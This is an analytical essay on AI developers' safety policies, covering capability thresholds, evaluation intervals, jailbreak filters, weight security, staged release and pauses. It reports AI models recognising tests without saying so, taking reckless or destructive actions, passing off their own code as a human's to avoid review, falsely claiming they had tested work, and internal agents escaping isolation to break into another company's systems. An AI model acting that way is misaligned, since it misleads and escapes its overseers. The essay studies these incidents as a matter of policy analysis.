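The example also shows why the threshold is harder to meet than it sounds. AI tools can improve algorithms much more readily than they can build chip factories. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27, or 3 × 3 × 3, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress, and Cotra estimates that doubling the rate takes roughly ten times the labour.

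Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold. In February 2026 it wrote of compressing two years of progress from the period 2018–2024 into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. It corrected that reading in April. In July it considered a case in which easy ideas are running out and progress would have fallen to half its old speed, but AI tools bring it back to where it was. AI has then doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI builds better AI at an increasing pace.

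That decision makes sense for a company trying to detect a runaway process, but it also means a company could depend on AI for half its progress without meeting the conditions for acceleration. Anthropic made the change on 8 July, and outside reviewers think it may already have passed the threshold by 15 July.

### The November 2026 determination

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's staff, who saw the private version, agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains the disagreement by reporting that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the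 private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just under two.

Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of two. In Anthropic's own example, effective compute grows about 76-fold in a year at 1.97 and 81-fold at two. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, but most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

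Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

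Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and said explicitly that it had not relied on observations of current ones. The policy allows this, since the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling. That wording is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waits for a faster trend to show up in its results will recognise the acceleration only when it is well under way.

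A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable released model. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the prospectus describes where the company is heading. METR's tests support the card on substitution. Based on observations from September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

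Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly to the card's conclusion, since METR had just estimated that research at Anthropic was going nearly twice as fast as before. Cotra had read the policy alongside METR's assessment on 6 November and concluded that the company was already past the threshold. Both have a point, because the pace of a company's progress isn't a property of any one model. A developer that tests each model separately can keep finding that none has crossed the threshold while the company as a whole crosses it.

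*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's eleven-week assessment, which drew on internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. The evidence for the second condition is fairly good. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On the third condition, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

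The doubling is the least certain part. METR's central estimate is about two, but the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Because growth compounds, small differences in this factor have large effects. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a factor of 1.1 gives 11-fold growth, 1.4 gives about 22-fold and 2.9 gives about 585-fold.

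Anthropic may have better evidence than this, but outsiders cannot see it. According to Zinner, METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus does not identify the models, the expected acceleration or the date. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The determination is still credible, mainly because Anthropic had little to gain from telling investors that its research might be getting out of control. Acting on a forecast was also cautious, but nobody else can check whether a company has met a threshold when it relies on a forecast to decide.

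Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, but does not oblige the company to stop.

### Safety buffers and test intervals

Developers test their models at intervals, and a model can gain a dangerous ability between tests. A safety buffer is meant to deal with this. The developer sets a warning level far enough below the real threshold that a model which passes one test should still be under the threshold at the next.

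Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests included a sixfold buffer, so a model that narrowly passed should have remained safe even with six times the effective compute. Since the next test was due at four times, the margin for error was 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several failures. It had finished its most recent round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, so it had relied on rough estimates. Anthropic judged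 that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

The delay was trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. The weak elicitation was more serious, because a test that gets less than a model's best performance can miss the ability it is meant to detect. The missing buffer was worse still, because without knowing how far a model is from the threshold, a developer can only guess how long it is safe to wait before testing again.

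Anthropic responded by dropping the sixfold figure and allowing up to six months between full assessments. It said that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Both reasons are reasonable, but a longer interval with an unknown buffer is tolerable only while progress is steady. Anthropic noted at the time that capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly.

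Its later example of 9-fold and 81-fold growth shows what happens when progress speeds up.

| | Normal pace (9× a year) | Doubled pace (81× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for effective compute to grow fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to use up a sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Growth in six months | 3× | 9× |

At the normal pace, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months, so developers who test every six months use up about 60% of it between tests. At the doubled pace, it lasts less than five months, so they exceed it before the next test. These growth rates are only illustrative, but at any rate, a calendar-based schedule becomes less safe as research accelerates. A schedule based on effective compute keeps its margin by requiring more frequent tests. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind combined the two approaches, aiming to test after every sixfold increase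 in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on reports. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they were up to 30 days earlier. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. These extra reports help because changes in the models trigger them. But the 30 days for an internal model begin only when Anthropic decides that the risk has grown, and the company has told investors that it noticed one acceleration only after it had happened.

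### Whether tests can show that a model has crossed a line

A more basic objection is that no schedule will help if the tests cannot show when a model has crossed a risk threshold. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes a grey zone in which tests show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. The people who designed the first policies had hoped the tests would give a clear signal, like a smoke alarm. Instead, a model tends to pass the easy tests, which reassured developers when earlier models failed them, and it may stay for a long time in a range where nobody can say whether it is dangerous.

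Biology is the clearest case. When models did badly on written questions about laboratory work, developers could reasonably conclude that the models would not help a novice much. Models now do well on such questions, so developers can no longer draw that conclusion from them. But a good written answer does not show that a novice can carry out the procedure with real equipment. To find out, researchers have to run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Karnofsky mentions one such trial, and the research group Active Site published the results of another large one in February 2026.

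Active Site's researchers recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

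That range includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial boost, so even a large and careful trial left the models in the grey zone. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and by the time the results came out, developers had released stronger models. The results could not settle whether those newer models were safe. This is a reason to run such trials more often, but counting on one to finish before a release would be unwise.

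Other tests are weak because nobody has said what result would count as crossing the threshold. For the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic had experts work with Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems and asked graders to score their reports. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In one of the two exercises, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have shown that it had, a question that matters to anyone who wants a threshold to constrain a developer.

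A test score in the dangerous range may not settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. When Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, a version without the usual refusals scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to tell strong models apart. These are good reasons to distrust the test, but they applied equally before the model took it. If a developer discovers such flaws only after an unwelcome score, it will find it hard to persuade anyone that it would have examined a welcome score as closely.

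Measurement became harder during 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on what the model could do, but couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find a limit by testing alone. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Mythos 5 made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered.

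Measurement is getting harder partly because evaluators need tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and as models improve, those tasks take skilled people days or weeks. Someone has to design each task and pay people to attempt it for comparison. If answers can't be checked automatically, as when METR asked models to design new evaluations, staff have to judge them one by one. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its analysis that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed and might have stronger hidden abilities.

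Defenders of thresholds can reply that a safety rule requires only a decision about who bears the burden of uncertainty, not certainty itself. Anthropic made such a decision in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. A model whose distance from a threshold is unclear is therefore treated as dangerous. With a buffer, the developer also acts before the evidence is conclusive.

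This reply is correct but incomplete. The approach worked for known biological weapons in 2025, when several developers added safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. This was practical because the safeguards existed and the models remained useful with them. Automated AI research is a harder case. Anthropic thinks a developer at that threshold should be able to protect its models even from attackers backed by leading states, and its plan for getting there includes research projects it calls "moonshots". When the safeguards do not yet exist, treating a doubtful model as dangerous means holding it back, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to do that regardless of what its competitors did. It now recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but says it cannot commit to the full standard alone.

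Reversing the burden also requires someone to judge whether the argument is strong enough. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which is close to what METR found at the company that autumn. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key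 field of research.

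## Safeguards and staged release

A developer whose model reaches or nears a threshold can make the model harder to misuse, restrict who gets access, or both. These choices depend on each other, because a developer that trusts its filters can release the model to everybody, while one that doesn't can still give access to a few hundred people whose identities it has checked.

### What each safeguard protects against

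Filters protect against people who ask a model for dangerous help. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but users can often defeat a refusal with a carefully worded prompt, called a jailbreak. A filter is usually a separate model, known as a classifier, that checks the request and the answer and intervenes if either looks dangerous, so an attacker has to get the same conversation past two systems. A filter can also let the conversation continue with a weaker model. When the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a high-risk request, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The user still gets an answer, but its quality is limited by the older model's abilities.

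A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus, and a filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish between them. Vetted access addresses this problem. Under the scheme in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic can exempt an organisation from some filters after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage rules in the past. Vetting mainly protects legitimate work, and it creates a risk that someone will steal or abuse an approved account. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt customers and can turn the filters back on.

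Monitoring finds misuse that the filters miss. A filter runs while the user waits, which limits how much computation it can use. Software that reviews conversations afterwards can be slower and more accurate. The review comes too late to block the answers in those conversations, but it shows the developer which jailbreaks are in use and how often the filters interrupt harmless work.

Filters, vetting and monitoring are no use against someone who steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Developers therefore also need to secure the weights, and stronger models will attract more capable thieves.

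These measures do little if the model itself does harm that nobody asked for, so developers also collect evidence about how it behaves. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran automated tests of the model's conduct, reviewed reports from early use and measured activity inside the network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its internal activity suggested that it registered these actions as transgressions while taking them. The model also showed significant signs of recognising tests, which it did not always mention in its written reasoning.

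Anthropic still judged the risk from the model's own behaviour to be very low. Good behaviour in a test only weakly supports that judgement if the model recognises the test, so reports from ordinary use matter more. Developers can use such evidence to decide how much freedom to give a model and how closely to watch it, though the evidence does not itself block harmful actions.

### Security levels for model weights

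The most widely used scale for weight security comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attackers a system could probably stop.

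| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
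| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Model weights are attractive to steal because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and less than half a cent for having such a model process about 750 words.

The higher levels restrict how developers can work. At SL3, a developer has to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and make the rest work through software that is hard to copy from. At SL4, it has to build some protections into hardware because it can no longer rely on software alone. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*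 now provides a first version of a standard for data centres at this level, but building and running a data centre that meets it is much harder than writing the standard.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Security specialists would therefore dispute a developer's claim to meet SL4.

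No level of weight security fully protects the know-how behind a model, such as better training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to cover this know-how. A developer can lock weights in one place, but its know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. A rival with enough computing power could use that know-how to train a similar model without stealing anything from a server.

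### The ASL-3 protections of May 2025

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this.

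To build the filters, Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial conversations of each kind, and trained classifiers on them. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. Biosecurity experts had advised Anthropic that making such a weapon is long, difficult work that often fails, so a model would help mostly by answering many questions over a long period. An attacker would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a method that works reliably on question after question. A trick that works only once, or that badly damages the quality of the answers, is much less useful.

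Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned how to respond. It paid researchers who reported them and had specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for others. Once it learns of a jailbreak, it can have a model write many variations and retrain the filters on them, a process it expected to take days or weeks. This works best against attacks that resemble the original.

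The company also added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission soon expires. Company computers run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

That limit could work because it gives the security team far longer to notice a theft. The weights of a leading model can take up several terabytes. A thief could copy two terabytes in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but would need more than two days at ten megabytes a second and more than three weeks at one megabyte a second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped to lower them over time. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate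 work.

ASL-3 security looks close to RAND's SL3, but Anthropic did not aim to stop some dangerous attackers: state hackers who target the company specifically, and employees who already have access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the model would add little to what a state can already do. That is a fair argument about a state's own use of the model, but a state could also pass stolen weights to somebody less capable.

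The protections inconvenienced users mainly through false alarms. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* acknowledged that the filters might occasionally block legitimate requests and would add a "moderate" amount of computing, but gave no figure for either. The demand on the company's staff was clearer, with 5.2% of employees working on security or related jobs.

The evidence that the filters work is encouraging but comes mostly from Anthropic. Testers it paid to break the filters found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had identified fixes. It has kept the same kind of filter on all its recent frontier models. But a real attacker, unlike a paid tester, would not report what they found. The absence of a known attack is also weak evidence that the filters work, because few people try to build biological weapons.

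### From internal use to open weights

A developer can learn more about its safeguards by widening access gradually. In its 2023 paper, the UK government advised putting small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones, so that developers can notice harm and reduce it before it becomes too large or unavoidable. Developers often add a group of trusted testers between internal use and public access, which gives roughly this order:

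1. **Internal use.** The developer's own staff use the model. The company can switch it off at once and inspect everything it has done.
2. **Trusted testers.** A few outside organisations get access on agreed terms. The developer knows who they are and can end the arrangement.
3. **Public access through an interface.** Anyone can send requests, but the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can still add filters, ban users or withdraw the model, although customers may by then depend on it.
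4. **Added tools and autonomy.** The model can browse the web, send messages or change files. The developer can remove the tools later, but it can't unsend a message or always recover a deleted file.
5. **Open weights.** Anyone can download the model, alter it and run it without the developer's knowledge. Nobody can recall the copies.

Staged release is good at finding common faults, but the developer still needs to monitor for rare ones afterwards. Suppose 200 testers each hold ten conversations a day with a new model, or 2,000 in all. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations will turn up about once every five days, soon enough to fix before release. If the developer had gone straight to a public that holds ten million conversations a day, the same fault would have appeared about 1,000 times on the first day. But a fault that appears once in ten million conversations would take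 the testers nearly 14 years to find, on average, and the public about a day. Staged release also reveals less about misuse, because developers choose trusted testers who are unlikely to attempt it.

The order of the stages reflects how widely a model spreads and how easily the developer can reverse a step. It doesn't match the level of danger for every model, and developers can combine stages. An agent on a developer's own network may have more tools and freedom than any product the public can buy. The same caution applies to systems less advanced than frontier models, such as an assistant that a hospital pilots on one ward.

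Publishing a model's weights differs from the earlier release steps, which all leave the developer some way to respond. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires testers to show that attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help. The company noted that this might be difficult or impossible to show for a model with published weights, since users could probably remove or bypass the safeguards through further training. The UK paper acknowledged the same problem but added that open models have significant benefits for researchers, including safety researchers, and that these may sometimes outweigh the risks. This is a reason to publish the weights of many models, but only after the earlier release steps.

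### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

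Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

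By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, stated that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public one week later.

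The two announcements are easier to reconcile because the public received a model with new filters. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but its filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other topics. They pass hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Anthropic had written on 2 June that safeguards should be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to stop defenders. The filters it released a week later seem to have achieved strength by blocking much of what both groups wanted. Putting strength before precision was sensible, but a week gave outsiders very little time to examine safeguards that the company had just described as missing.

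Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the filters, without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity filters extremely difficult, "though not impossible". After a US government order had taken both models off the market for under three weeks, the company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Without a shared scale, a company can dismiss a jailbreak as minor when officials regard it as an emergency. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the scale would help developers sort new findings and describe the danger consistently to governments.

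The filters interfered with a noticeable amount of ordinary work. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so the filters may have affected up to 5% of sessions. The share was presumably much higher among biologists and security engineers than among other users. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it would block some harmless requests at first.

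Anthropic loosened the filters in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. The founder of one software company told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic says the new public model, Fable 5.1, also lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, while its filters still aim to stop the other risky exchanges that Fable 5 blocked.

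A large fall in filter interventions benefits users, but it could mean that the filters have become more accurate or merely more permissive. Telling which also requires knowing how many dangerous requests get through. In October, Anthropic reduced its reliance on filters for professional users by expanding its vetting programme to three levels of access. Security teams can apply for the level that matches their work.

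### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro itself by taking material about cyberattacks out of the training data before releasing the model on 23 October 2026.

Leaving out such material is unlikely to remove a model's hacking ability completely, because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which a developer has good reason to keep. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning.

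Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. For open weights, leaving material out of the training data is a more suitable safeguard than a filter, because users can switch a filter off. But a determined user can train the model further on the missing material, which may require little data. A test of the model as published may therefore understate what an attacker could do with it. For this reason, the UK government recommended in 2023 that outside evaluators be able to fine-tune a model when they assess the risks of spreading it widely.

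Moonshot followed the recommended order in one respect, by releasing the model before its weights, but it published the weights only twelve days later. A firm can discover a common fault in that time, but learning how attackers would use the model takes far longer.

Anthropic's and Moonshot's approaches fail in different ways. If attackers get around Fable 5's filters, they can use the full hacking ability of a very strong model, but Anthropic can repair the filters or withdraw the model. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is more dangerous than Moonshot expected, Moonshot can only warn people and do better with the next model.

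### Internal deployment

Keeping a model inside the company avoids the risk of public misuse, but using it there is still a form of scaling. Staff use the newest and least familiar models, often to write code and run experiments on the company's own computers. A company that goes from ten agents doing this work to a thousand has greatly increased deployment, even if it has no new customers.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got past the limits meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had taken part. This kind of harm occurs before release, so a developer that checks for safety only at release is too late to prevent it.

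Smaller failures can matter for the same reason. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes one case in which the model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, and another in which it falsely said it had tested its work from end to end. Extra code reviews are among the controls Anthropic introduced in 2025 to protect the systems that hold its model weights, and it was already using Claude to help review routine changes. When a company uses a model both to write code and to check it, deception about who wrote the code could weaken the security of the model itself.

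RAND lists internal deployment as one of five settings in which a developer must protect model weights, along with training, research, public access and copies that customers run on their own premises. Useful safeguards during internal deployment include narrow permissions, monitoring of what agents do, and human approval for changes to security systems. These safeguards slow the work, and a company in a hurry will notice the delay every day without seeing the accidents they prevent.

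### The case against restricting access

Staged release lets the developer decide who benefits first, and in April 2026 Anthropic chose many of the largest companies in the world. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) described the first recipients as "a handful of major technology firms". They could search their products for flaws with a model that smaller competitors and most independent researchers could not get. By June, about 200 organisations had or were about to get access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

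The main reply is that a head start for defenders has to begin with the software most people depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) supported the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software, which small companies use too.

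By June, according to Anthropic, the partners' main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. This also supports the restriction, because giving the model to thousands more people would have sent many more reports to the same overworked maintainers. Attackers would not have faced that backlog, since a single working flaw can be enough for them.

The reply is convincing for a short delay with a clear purpose, but less so as the delay goes on. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Once attackers can get such a model elsewhere, keeping it from small security firms protects nobody. A developer that restricts a model should therefore say what it expects defenders to accomplish in the meantime, and widen access as they accomplish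 it. Anthropic's expansions in June and October fit this pattern, although they may have seemed slow to a small firm that needed the tool in May.

Anthropic's Fable 5 has filters for requests that would help someone build a competing frontier model. Giving defenders a head start cannot justify this restriction, because there are no flaws for them to repair. Anthropic's stated safety reason was that it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but the restriction also protects its business. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the release, says the motives may be mixed and still considers the restriction legitimate.

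Anthropic's first version of this restriction was much harder to defend. It planned to make Fable 5 less effective on some of these requests without telling the user. A researcher who sees a refusal can use another model, but one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may mistake it for a genuine failure and draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. Researchers objected strongly, and within two days the company apologised and made the intervention visible (Willison, 2026). Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction altogether.

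## Pausing when safeguards are missing, and the problem of competitors

A developer that lacks the safeguards its next step requires must hold off until it has them. METR and Anthropic both accepted this in 2023, and both also allowed for the case where one developer stops and its competitors continue. In February 2026 Anthropic decided it could no longer promise to stop alone. Nine months later it announced it had stopped or delayed several things anyway.

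### What a pause covers and what it takes

A developer can pause training, internal use or release. Pausing training stops a new capability from developing, so there is nothing to steal or misuse. Pausing internal use leaves the weights on the company's servers but keeps the model away from the company's code and experiments. Pausing release protects only against outsiders, and staff may still use the model to build its successor. A company that pauses only release can therefore truthfully announce a pause without slowing its research.

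OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the kind of pause to the level of danger. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. If the safeguards for a High model are missing, OpenAI must not deploy it but can continue training it.

Any of these pauses takes preparation. Somebody needs the authority to order one at short notice, because agents can do damage faster than a committee can meet. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI added monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools trigger a pause automatically, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

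Contracts and the cost of idle chips can make a pause harder. A company that has promised a customer its next model by a certain date has a reason not to pause. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts for consistency with its policy, which gives it a chance to remove such promises. A firm that rents chips for a hypothetical $10 million a day still pays $420 million for them during a six-week pause.

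The developer also needs a plan for the time it gains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that pausing made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently as agents, so researchers could not study those dangers in them. Amodei thinks they now can, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A pause also needs a condition for restarting. Without one, it is likely to end when the commercial pressure becomes too strong, whether or not the risk has fallen.

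### Exceptions for reckless competitors

METR's 2023 proposal included an exception that Campos called the "white knight clause". A developer could continue past its own limits in some scenarios if it believed other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted every other way to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would still have to work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. METR also wanted the developer to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

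The developer decides for itself whether its competitors are reckless enough and whether it has tried everything else, which makes this test less demanding than it looks. The test does require the developer to tell a government that its own product poses an immediate danger of catastrophe, which few companies would want to do.

Anthropic put its own exception in a footnote and later broadened it, according to GovAI's analysis. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, extended it to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, while making a serious case to the US government for regulation.

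OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it.

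Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This reservation could apply whenever similar measures were lacking elsewhere, even if nobody had made a dangerous release. The company has since revised the framework twice, in September 2025 and, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, on 17 April 2026.

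### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. It gave three reasons. First, its tests had produced ambiguous results, which made a weak public case for action. Second, political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the US federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

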